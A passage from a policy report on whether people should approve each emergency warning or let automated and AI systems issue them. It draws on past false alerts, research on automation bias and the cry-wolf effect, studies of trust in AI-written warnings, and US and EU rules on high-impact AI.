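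The state had no procedure for telling residents that sirens had sounded by mistake. Emergency staff in Clallam County learned of the activation when they heard the sirens. The sheriff's office had to find out whether the threat was real before it could reassure anyone. It posted an all-clear at 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the federal bulletin.

### Correctly approved and wrongly sent

On January 9, 2025, two days after the Eaton Fire began, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near another fire, the Kenneth Fire in West Hills. They drew the right area on the map and the approver did nothing wrong, but at 3:56 p.m. the alert went to the whole county, nearly ten million people.

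The alert's boundary was lost somewhere between the county's screen and the phone networks. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), from his office, blames a software failure at Genasys, the county's supplier. The company believes a network disruption stopped the boundary from uploading to IPAWS's phone-alert channel. Without a boundary, the alert defaulted to the entire county, and the software showed no warning.

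Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress it knew of no obvious anomaly on the screen while staff prepared the message. Another approver looking at that screen would have seen a correct alert. The message was vague about location, so people who received it by mistake couldn't easily tell that it was meant for somebody else.

Staff caught the error afterwards, canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later, much faster than Hawaii or Ontario. But some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active for days. The county was first told that the likely cause was cell towers regaining power. Garcia's office later attributed the repeats to network overload, alerts without unique identifiers and long alert durations.

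Genasys could not reproduce the fault. "Is it our software? I don't know," its chief executive, Richard Danforth, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). The company added a message that appears when an alert is about to go county-wide. This should work better than Hawaii's prompt because users see it only in unusual cases. It wouldn't catch a boundary that shifted or lost a corner, so a stronger check would compare the map the official drew with the one in the outgoing alert.

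Chile's false tsunami message seems to have failed at a similar point. On January 23, 2021, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near a Chilean base in Antarctica, and the national emergency office, Onemi, told people there to leave the beach. The message also reached phones across much of the country. About half an hour after the Antarctic earthquake, an unrelated one shook the area around Santiago, which could have seemed to some people to confirm the warning. TRT World reports that people began leaving the shore in Valparaíso and La Serena, thousands of kilometers from the base.

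Chile's interior minister said the next day that early evidence pointed to a technical problem rather than operator error, according to GORE Magallanes, the regional government. Researchers at CIGIDEN, a Chilean disaster research center, said the failure occurred in the last step, delivery to phones. If they are right, checking the operator's screen would have found nothing wrong. Someone would have had to compare the approved area with the area the phone network was about to reach.

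American networks don't make that judgment either. McGinnis explained that neither carriers nor broadcasters have any discretion to question whether an alert is wrong.

### Which checks would have worked

| False alert | What failed | Check that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2005 | An employee entered the wrong code in a planned test | Accept only the test code during a scheduled test |
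| Hawaii, 2018 | An officer apparently took a drill for an attack | A second officer's approval, or a check for a launch in military data |
| Ontario, 2020 | An officer used the live system for practice | A second person's approval, or a required reference number from the plant |
| Chile, 2021 | The phone message went beyond its target area | Compare the approved area with the delivery area before transmission |
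| Los Angeles County, 2025 | The alert lost its map after staff had drawn it | Compare the drawn map with the one in the outgoing alert |
| Washington, 2026 | Staff acted on a bulletin that did not cover the state | Compare the bulletin's area with the siren locations |

An authority could add every machine check in the table and still have a person approve each warning. The checks are all fixed rules that engineers could test in advance. They would need an emergency override, since a broken check could block a true warning.

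It's harder to say whether removing people would have helped. In Connecticut, Hawaii, Ontario and Washington, no instrument or official bulletin had reported a danger to the people warned, so an automatic system that acted only on such data would have sent nothing. Automatic release would not have helped in Los Angeles or Chile, where the fault seems to have occurred after the decision to warn. With no staff watching, the Los Angeles alert might have stayed active for much longer than three minutes.

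Automatic systems make other mistakes, as the Nevada earthquake alert showed, and engineers have to test those systems too. But the weather assistant that treated NWS test bulletins as real alerts made much the same mistake as the officer in Hawaii.

### The false alarms that nobody hears about

These six cases show how approval can fail, but not how often. When an official rejects a false warning, the public never receives it, so reporters have nothing to cover. IPAWS can't count rejected drafts because no one submits them, and alerting authorities don't routinely publish their own counts.

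Suppose two states each send one false alert in ten years. Officials in the first state also rejected 99 other false drafts in that time, while officials in the second received only one false draft and approved it. The two states have identical public records, even though reviewers stopped 99 percent of false alarms in the first and none in the second.

The public learned that staff had canceled the false gun alert at the Baltimore County school only because the police came anyway.

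Whether human approval is worth the delay depends largely on the share of false alarms that reviewers stop, and that figure is missing. In the earlier hypothetical flash flood example, a reviewer who answers within five minutes has to stop about 45 percent of false alarms for the benefits of approval to equal the harm from delay. An authority that doesn't know whether its own reviewers stop 20 or 90 percent can't tell whether approval does more good than harm. It could estimate the figure by including realistic false draft warnings in exercises and counting how many its staff approve.

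### People checking a machine's work

The six false alerts began with people or with delivery software. If an AI system drafted the warnings, officials would instead have to read text that is usually right and find the rare mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this difficult.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Half could see correct suggestions from a language model for six written cases, and the other half could see suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second.

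No group worked without the model, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The experiment still suggests that expertise and training don't reliably protect people from a plausible error. The doctors also had time to think, which an official approving a flash flood warning at 3:00 a.m. might not have.

The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in an image-labeling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, probably because flagging an error meant more work. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

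Alerting software could easily create the same incentive. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means rewriting 360 characters and redrawing a map, a tired official has a reason to approve. A "hold" button that passed the draft to a colleague would make rejecting it easier. These participants were labeling images, however, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an emergency office.

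Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In the expert review described earlier, one AI-written warning in 200 gave wrong advice. At that rate, an office that sent 40 warnings a year would see such a draft about once every five years. By then, the official on duty might have approved every previous draft without finding a serious error. Better models would make errors rarer and give reviewers even less practice at spotting them.

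ZeroEyes, a company whose software scans security camera footage for guns, sends each detection to human analysts before alerting a school. In December 2025, the software flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The analysts passed the alert on, and the school went into lockdown.

A company executive denied that this was an error and said the student had been holding the instrument like a rifle. That defense has some merit, because missing a real gun would be far worse than an unnecessary lockdown. Under the cost-loss rule, an analyst should therefore forward an image even if it probably shows something harmless. A reviewer who follows that rule will have good reason to let many false alarms through, even though some people expect human review to remove nearly all of them.

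Ben Green argued against relying on this kind of review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green wrote that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that because the policies seem to solve the problem, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

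Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and put both claims before the public for approval. A county that bought an AI warning writer and promised that "a human approves every message" would fail that test unless it had measured what its approvers catch. An earthquake system that openly has no approver avoids one of the problems, since nobody can mistake a token review for a safeguard. But Green's argument doesn't lead to automatic release, because the agency running the system would still have to justify its error rate.

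### Whether forecasters improve on forecast models

A reviewer can adjust a machine's output as well as accept or reject it. Forecasters do this, and for decades their changes usually improved the output. How much their changes still help depends on the hazard and the model.

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens et al., 2018) describes an early attempt to divide the work between forecasters and software. Over four years of trials, NWS forecasters used software that outlined dangerous storms and estimated the probability of severe weather. They could leave a storm to the software, adjust its estimates or take over completely. The forecasters kept up with the storms and gave more attention to explaining how confident they were, which emergency managers wanted. They used the software's first estimates more each year as the tools improved.

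Those trials are too old to show what machines can do now, and they mainly tested how people and software could work together. They still show that forecasters trusted the software more in some storms than in others. An approval system needs that kind of selective trust, but it helps only if people can tell when the software is likely to be wrong.

The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season was a much harder test for human forecasters. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts through September 6. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent five days ahead, and roughly matched them on storm strength.

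The center's forecasters had access to AI models when they made those official forecasts. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools. The forecasters' storm tracks were therefore less accurate on average than those from one of the tools they had available. If an approver's only job were to improve the predicted track, this would be good evidence for leaving the model's track unchanged.

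It covers part of one season, and an average can hide a storm in which a forecaster spots a serious error. The center's forecasters also try to avoid large jumps from one forecast to the next. This can make their forecasts somewhat less accurate, but it keeps a county from ordering an evacuation in the morning and withdrawing it in the afternoon. Measuring forecast error in miles doesn't capture this benefit.

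The result would matter more for hazards that leave only minutes to review a warning. If a model beats forecasters on flash floods or tornadoes by a similar margin, an approver who changes its estimate may both delay the warning and make it less accurate. An agency can't infer that margin from hurricane tracks, so it would need to compare the model with forecasters on the hazard itself.

### Judging consequences and answering for them

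A human approver can improve a hurricane warning without improving the forecast, because deciding which towns should evacuate takes more than predicting where the storm will go. Officials also have to consider how long the roads will take to clear, whether hospitals can move their patients and how many people will be driving through the night. They may know that a bridge is closed or that a festival has filled the beach, and the forecast model may have no data on either.

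Officials can settle much of this beforehand, but they will find it much harder to anticipate a fire at a shelter or two hazards that call for opposite actions, such as a tornado, when people should go to their basements, and a flash flood, when they should stay out of them. Human approval can help most in these cases, if the official has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

People also want someone to answer for a warning. After the Hawaii alert, Senator Brian Schatz argued that whoever detects a missile should be responsible for telling the public. At a 2018 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), he pointed out that joining the alert system gives a state the technical means to warn people but not the expertise to know when a missile is coming. He and other senators proposed making the federal government mainly responsible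 for missile warnings. Under that plan, the approver would be close to the evidence, as NWS forecasters are when they issue a flood warning.

Having a named approver doesn't guarantee that blame will be assigned correctly. The Hawaii officer received death threats. The FCC's investigators did find human error, but they gave equal weight to the agency's letting one person alert the entire state and to software that barely distinguished a test from an attack. In Los Angeles, the staff who approved the alert had drawn the correct map, and disciplining them would not have stopped the software from losing it again.

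## How false alarms and AI authorship affect public trust

A false alarm wastes people's time and may make them less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers call this second harm the cry-wolf effect, or the false alarm effect. The earlier flash flood example favored human approval under the assumption that each false alarm cut the benefit of the following year's warnings by 2 percent, but not without it. If the true figure is close to zero, that argument for approval fails. If it is 10 percent, a machine that raises many false alarms could leave a town worse protected than a slow official would.

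### Salting roads in the laboratory

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) examined how the effect of false alarms changes with the spacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and time pressure, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the most direct laboratory test for weather warnings. The study used psychology students to test Roulston and Smith's proposal that authorities could protect trust by warning only when they were more certain.

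Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A computer advised most of the students whether to salt. LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms. The analysis covered 354 students.

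| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, out of 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' choices with those of a group that had no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but false alarms explained only about 3 percent of the variation in trust. Students trusted the computer most at the 40 percent threshold but ignored its advice, presumably because it repeatedly recommended leaving the roads unsalted on nights that looked risky.

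LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) concluded in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling students the chance of freezing improved their decisions by about $50 a night on average, slightly more than moving from the worst warning threshold to the best one, without holding back any warnings.

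The false alarm rates in this experiment ranged only from 53 to 68 percent, so it can't show how people respond to a system that is nearly always right. Nobody was in danger, and the most a student could lose was a small cash prize. An earlier version of the task suggests that people can give up on a machine quickly. Nearly 60 percent of the computer's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

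### Tornado deaths and tornado surveys

About three in four American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2004 were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared places with different false alarm ratios over those years. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more.

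Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but casualty records don't show whether the victims ignored a warning. The analysis allowed for factors such as tornado strength and the length of the warning. Even so, tornadoes in some places may be harder both for forecasters to detect and for residents to see coming, which could raise false alarms and deaths there without any loss of trust.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted the agency less were also less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. A comparison with the agency's records showed that people's opinions of the warnings depended partly on how accurate the warnings had been. These findings support the cry-wolf hypothesis,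 but only for what people say they would do.

Two other surveys asked people what they did during a real event. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. The table gives effects on the odds of acting (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting).

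| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 804, by phone, in 17 counties | 4,162, online, in 12 southeastern states |
| Timing | Within a month of each event, 2008 to 2010 | Summer 2016, about a past tornado |
| Odds of acting if the actual false alarm ratio is 10 points higher | 18% lower | 3 to 6% higher, not significant |
| Odds of acting if people believe the ratio is higher | No significant change | 8% higher for each 10 points |

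If half the people in a county would normally act on a warning, 18 percent lower odds would reduce that to about 45 percent. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, fell further, by 39 percent for each 10-point increase in the false alarm rate.

### Why the studies disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two surveys. Given the larger survey's margins of error, the odds probably fall by no more than about 6 percent for each 10 points.

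The smaller survey's 804 interviews came from only 17 counties, so there were only 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest grade, and the analysis did not adjust for that. A person who can hear an EF4 tornado has a good reason to take shelter whatever the county's false alarm record. Only 11 percent of the households that the interviewers tried to interview took part. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

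The survey by Lim and colleagues has a different problem, which is that the average respondent lived in a county where 87 or 88 percent of tornado warnings had been false. For about 30 percent of respondents, the figure was 100 percent. People who have learned that most warnings are false may not respond to the difference between 80 and 100 percent. The false alarm rate could still have an effect between, say, 20 and 60 percent, where a good automatic system might operate.

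Residents also know little about the official false alarm ratio. Those in the Southeast estimated it at 39 percent on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were unrelated to their own county's record. In the phone survey, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the ratio was above 50 percent in most areas.

This makes sense because the NWS counts a warning as false if the tornado struck just outside the warned area or if nobody could confirm that there was one. Most residents never find out, because the agency doesn't tell the public afterward which warnings were false. A correct warning can also look false to the many people in the warned area who never see the tornado.

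If people don't know the false alarm ratio, it's hard to see how it could change their behavior. Trainor and colleagues accept that they can't fully explain their result. The other survey's opposite result is just as odd. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act, possibly because people who take shelter every time notice more often when nothing happens.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would respond after a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 38 percent said they would second-guess the next warning, and 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding. The last answer matters most for automatic release because it means more milling, the delay while people seek confirmation before acting.

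In the same surveys, 1,341 people said they had stayed put during a past tornado because they didn't think the storm was a threat, and 459 because they didn't believe the alert was accurate. An authority may get more people to act by telling them exactly which streets are in danger than by cutting its false alarms.

### Near misses and alarms about nothing

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the phone survey, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that didn't develop as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. About 7 percent meant a test or a malfunction, such as a siren that went off by accident.

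People seem to tolerate the first kind fairly well. LeClerc's literature review cites a study in which drivers were more forgiving of a false alarm when they could recognize its cause. It also cites an analysis of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again. In the southeastern surveys, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

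Nearly all of this evidence comes from warnings prompted by real storms, whereas the false earthquake alert in Nevada came only from bad readings. People who look outside after a false tornado warning will often see a black sky and conclude that the forecaster was being careful, but they may see a dry creek if a broken gauge has triggered a flood warning. The tornado research therefore probably understates, by an unknown amount, how much trust an automatic system would lose through malfunctions.

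The evidence is compatible with almost no loss of trust from an occasional near miss, and with a serious loss in places where most warnings are false. An authority doing the calculation from the earlier section shouldn't let its decision on requiring approval depend on one assumed percentage for that loss. It could try both zero and 5 percent, and if the answer changes, it has a reason to start with a small trial and track how many people act on each warning.

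### Alerts that people switch off

An alert about a real danger can still do harm if it reaches people far away or arrives repeatedly. Sutton told Congress that a RAND survey, conducted after the 2023 national test of phone alerts, found that Texas had the highest share of people who had opted out of phone alerts. Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which are for abducted children, and routinely sends them statewide, so an alert can wake a parent in El Paso about an abduction hundreds of miles away.

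The link is suggestive, but Sutton cautioned that nobody knows whether fatigue is why people opt out. Texans may differ from other Americans in other ways. In a separate 2025 study, Sutton and Michele Wood found that emergency managers and the public gave the same main causes of warning fatigue: irrelevant alerts, overly frequent alerts, and poor content. State legislatures have added to the problem by creating more than 40 named alerts for missing people, such as the Purple Alert and the Gold Alert, and the same name can mean different things in different states.

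Opting out of alerts is harder to reverse than ordinary distrust. People who doubt a warning still receive the next one and may change their minds when it proves right, but a better record can't win back people who have switched alerts off, because they don't receive the later warnings.

The damage also spreads to other agencies because they all reach phones through the same system. Suppose a county's software sends a false evacuation order to a million phones and 1 percent of the owners turn off all their alerts. The weather service then can't send tornado warnings to those 10,000 phones. Sutton pointed out that people who turn off their alerts would also miss them when they traveled to other states. A county that considers only the effects on itself will therefore set its warning threshold lower than is best for everyone else.

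Some increase in false alarms may not drive people away. The flood detectors in the earlier example gave each county only about one false alarm every two years, and residents of many southeastern counties already put up with more false tornado warnings than that. The greater danger is software that sends too many messages during a single event.

On June 9, 2026, a severe storm in Manitoba brought large hail, winds of more than 100 kilometers an hour and a confirmed tornado near Ste. Anne. There was good reason to warn people, but some residents received 16 to 20 notifications, including people well outside the threatened area (Blake, 2026, *CRTC Demands Answers From Bell, Rogers, Telus Over Emergency Alert Spam*). Canada's telecommunications regulator asked three phone companies and Pelmorex, which runs the alert system, to explain the repeated messages by September 11.

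Canada's weather agency has started drawing warning areas as shapes on a map, which forecasters can update as a storm moves. This should reduce unnecessary alerts, as long as updates don't set off the same phones again each time. An AI system could revise its forecast every minute, so it would need a firm rule about when a change is important enough to send. A reasonable rule would be to alert phones newly inside the danger area, and to alert the others again only if the recommended protective action changes.

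The FCC has approved phone alerts without the loud tone, which might make less urgent messages easier to tolerate. An automatic system could use them for doubtful warnings during the day, but they wouldn't wake anyone at night.

### What a follow-up message does

Authorities rarely send a second alert to say that a danger is over. When they do, they often write that the alert "has expired" or that they have canceled it, which leaves people to work out whether they are safe. *Are we safe yet?* (2025) tested follow-up messages on 815 residents of Portland, Oregon. Participants read an alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then read a follow-up about the alert's status, others read one saying that the danger had passed and what they could now do, and a control group read no follow-up.

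Both kinds of follow-up made the messages easier to understand and act on, reduced fear and anger, and made the sender seem more credible and open. On many of these measures, the follow-up about the danger and what to do next worked significantly better than the one about the alert's status. Most participants preferred to receive a follow-up.

*The Post-Alert Lexicon* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2025) turns this into templates for 45 hazards and for missing-person alerts. It advises telling people that the danger is over and that they can return to what they were doing, which the researchers found works better than the customary "all clear." The advice draws on experiments with the same three hazards, so it doesn't independently confirm the Portland result.

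These experiments concerned real dangers that had ended rather than false alarms. An agency that retracts a false alarm has to admit a mistake, which it doesn't have to do when it shares the good news that a wildfire is over. That admission could restore some credibility or draw attention to an error that people had barely noticed. Ontario's alert contractor advised against sending a second alert after the false nuclear warning. The Portland result is a reason to doubt that advice but doesn't refute it.

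If an automatic flood warning turned out to be false, the county in the earlier example could write:

> Alder County Emergency Management: The 3:10 AM flood alert for Miller Creek was a MISTAKE. A broken gauge caused it. The creek is low and is not flooding. You can go home now. We are repairing the gauge.

Most of this could be written in advance as a template, which would have spared Hawaii's staff much of their 38-minute delay. The message should also include a sentence on the cause, because people may be more forgiving if they know it. But the county has to confirm that the creek is low before sending the message. A broken gauge shows only that the first warning lacked good evidence, and the creek could still be rising.

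### Warnings that people believe an AI wrote

The people in these studies mostly judged warnings from forecasters, so the source of the error has made no difference so far. But an automatic warning might start with less trust simply because it comes from a machine.

The closest test comes from *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, which describes two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust rose further when both gave the same warning, and so did participants' intention to protect themselves. When the warnings differed, participants tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

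If that holds elsewhere, people might act on an automatically released AI flood warning before any official has spoken, which would save time. But they might also keep acting on it after an official issued a calmer message, so being able to stop a warning before release could be worth more than being able to contradict it afterward. However, confidence in government differs between countries, and these disasters were imagined.

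Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed another 619 people in China for *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*. Warnings from an AI, from experts and from both together all affected how people prepared for disasters. The subtitle, "Why experts + AI < 2?", indicates that combining the two sources had less effect than the researchers had expected. The study measured preparation, which people might do over days or weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether someone would leave home at 3:00 a.m.

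Research on other kinds of text suggests that an AI label modestly reduces credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made people rate content as less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. University of Kansas researchers gave people news releases about a corporate crisis, labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The message scored 4.82 out of 7 for credibility with the human label and 4.38 with the AI label, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*. The gap could be smaller for emergency alerts, because readers have more reason to suspect a company defending its reputation than a county warning of a flood.

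By contrast, a study in Austin, Texas, found that people often considered emergency preparedness messages more credible when an AI wrote them. University of Texas researchers surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean, then ran Facebook advertisements in February 2025, some written by people and some by an AI. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, the AI's messages caused more concern, while the human ones made people feel safer.

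Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, noted that feeling safe can discourage people from preparing. That is a fair point about advertisements, but an automatic warning shouldn't alarm people more than the danger justifies. The article doesn't mention labels telling viewers which advertisements an AI had written, so the difference may reflect the wording rather than what people think of AI. The team also had trouble with translation, particularly with regional variations and words that have no English equivalent, and such errors would affect the same communities.

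### Telling people that a machine was involved

An official alert carries an agency's name, and ShakeAlert's message includes no notice that it was sent without human approval. Agencies could also leave AI warnings unlabeled, which would avoid any loss of trust the label might cause. But they would risk losing trust if the public learned only after a false alarm that an AI had issued it.

*Building trust in AI during crises*, by Cheng, reports surveys of communication professionals and the public in the United States and Britain. Members of the public wanted to know when AI had helped to create a crisis message. Trust increased when the message disclosed this, especially if it also stressed human oversight. Cheng gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and the finding supports a procedure the research team promotes, in which a human expert reviews every AI-generated message.

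It's also hard to reconcile with the Kansas result, where naming an AI as the author lowered credibility. One difference is that Cheng's participants considered messages that AI had created or assisted with, some of which mentioned a human check, while the Kansas label named the AI as the sole author. People may object more to having no one in charge of the AI than to its use.

If so, sign-off has some value for trust even when it catches few errors. An agency that dropped it could no longer truthfully say that an official had reviewed the message, though it could say that officials had written the message in advance and chosen the water level that triggers it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people find that as reassuring, and the experiment would be simple to run with a flood siren or a tornado template.

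### Whether people forgive a machine less

It is not known whether a false alarm costs more trust when a machine issues it than when an official does. *To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference paper, sets out an experiment on almost exactly this question, in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert in a simulated social media feed. The alert comes from either an AI or a human, and it gives either the right shelter or an address and route that locals would recognize as wrong.

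The abstract describes the study's design and the researchers' expectations but reports no results. They expected trust to fall more sharply after an AI's mistake, citing earlier research in which people judged AI failures more harshly than human ones when the stakes were high.

To show that people forgive an AI's mistakes less than an official's, a study must find that trust falls further after the AI's mistake, not just that it ends up lower. Suppose an official's mistake lowers trust from 5.0 to 3.0 on a 7-point scale, and an AI's lowers it from 4.5 to 2.5. Trust in both fell by two points, so people trust the AI less afterward only because they trusted it less to begin with.

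Google's survey of its earthquake alerts is weak evidence that people can tolerate unneeded alerts, since most users who felt no shaking still valued the alert. But the survey did not compare these alerts with ones from an official. A wrong shelter address is also a worse mistake than an unneeded warning to take cover, because people who follow the directions may end up outside in a hurricane with nowhere to go.

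## Rules and oversight for machine-issued warnings

If officials stop approving individual warnings, someone must still decide which warnings a machine may send, check its record, and take responsibility for its mistakes. American and European law assigns some of these duties, but little of it was written for AI warnings.

### What American regulators have decided

The FCC (2025) began a broad review of phone and broadcast alerts in August 2025. It asked whether networked sensors should be able to use the alert systems to trigger protective actions, such as slowing trains or closing water valves, and how much government oversight this would require. It also asked whether limiting the systems to government senders would preserve public trust and democratic accountability. Its published summary of the questions didn't mention AI.

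Dreid (2025) reported in *FCC Told To Take Care When Adding AI To Public Alerts* that one California county had urged the FCC to be careful with AI and other new technologies. Digital Alert Systems (2025), which makes broadcast alert equipment, told the FCC that sensors could start alerts without human review when seconds matter, but only under strict conditions. Under its proposal, FEMA would certify each sensor network as a sender and limit it to a few hazards, such as tsunamis or radiation releases. Each machine-issued alert would use wording from approved templates and carry a label in its data, and a public authority would review the incident afterward.

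The company sells the boxes that would store those templates, so it has a financial interest in the plan. It also told the FCC that the NWS already automates certain tornado warnings, which conflicts with the inspector general's account that forecasters issue warnings themselves.

In June 2026 the FCC required broadcasters to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and restrict remote access to their equipment, but it declined to overhaul the older broadcast network. A summary by the FCC (2026) lists further proposals on matters such as duplicate alerts, warning areas and symbols, but none on AI or human approval. The FCC treats IPAWS as FEMA's responsibility, so the FCC's rules mostly govern how an alert is delivered after someone has decided to send it.

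Phone alerts also require that the danger be either observed or more than 50 percent likely, according to *Maximizing Trust in the Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) Service* (Woody and Ellison, 2014). In the earlier flash flood example, the best policy was to send any alert that was more than about 21 percent likely to be true. A machine following that policy would break the phone-alert standard whenever its estimate fell between 21 and 50 percent. An authority could use sirens or road signs for those warnings, but regulators would have to change the standard before phones could carry them.

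### Federal rules on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the most detailed American rules in memo M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for safety-critical decisions in emergency services. That presumption applies with or without human oversight, so requiring human sign-off wouldn't exempt a warning system.

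An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterward. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. That signature covers the system rather than individual warnings. If the agency can't meet the minimum requirements, it must safely stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

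OMB requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases," but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. In a footnote, it accepts that human approval is impracticable when a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency using the mechanism still has to decide who oversees it and who is accountable for it. The footnote easily covers an earthquake alert, but not a flood forecast issued a day ahead, because an official has time to read it.

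These rules bind the NWS and the USGS, but not counties or Google. They also exclude systems that follow only human-written rules, so they would cover a flood detector trained on past data but might not cover much of ShakeAlert. Engineers can inspect fixed rules, which is some reason to exclude them, but the Nevada false alarm came from a system that relied mostly on such rules.

OMB's memo M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memo that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added rules for buying language models and left M-25-21 in place. Vendors must now supply evaluation scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A high score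 on general questions is little evidence of whether a model will send people toward a closed bridge, so an agency would also need to run its own tests.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention public warnings. One entry covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances. Another covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

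Software that ranked emergency calls during a flood would therefore be high-risk, but software that warned the whole town about the flood probably wouldn't be, unless it was also a safety component of something on the list. This difference is hard to justify, because a false warning could affect far more people than a badly ranked call.

If a warning system counted as high-risk, Article 14 would require a design that let people oversee it effectively. Those people would have to be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European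 Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses on the list.

Article 50 could matter more in practice. An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A flood warning written by a language model would therefore probably need a label if it were sent without human sign-off. The label would take up characters in a phone alert and might slightly reduce its credibility. A template written by officials would avoid the problem.

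### Who is liable for a false or missing warning

People harmed by a bad federal warning usually struggle to win damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets them sue the US government for negligence, but it excludes "discretionary functions," which are decisions involving policy judgment. After lobster fishermen died in a storm off Massachusetts in 1980, their families argued that the government had failed to repair a faulty weather buoy. They won at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* in 1986.

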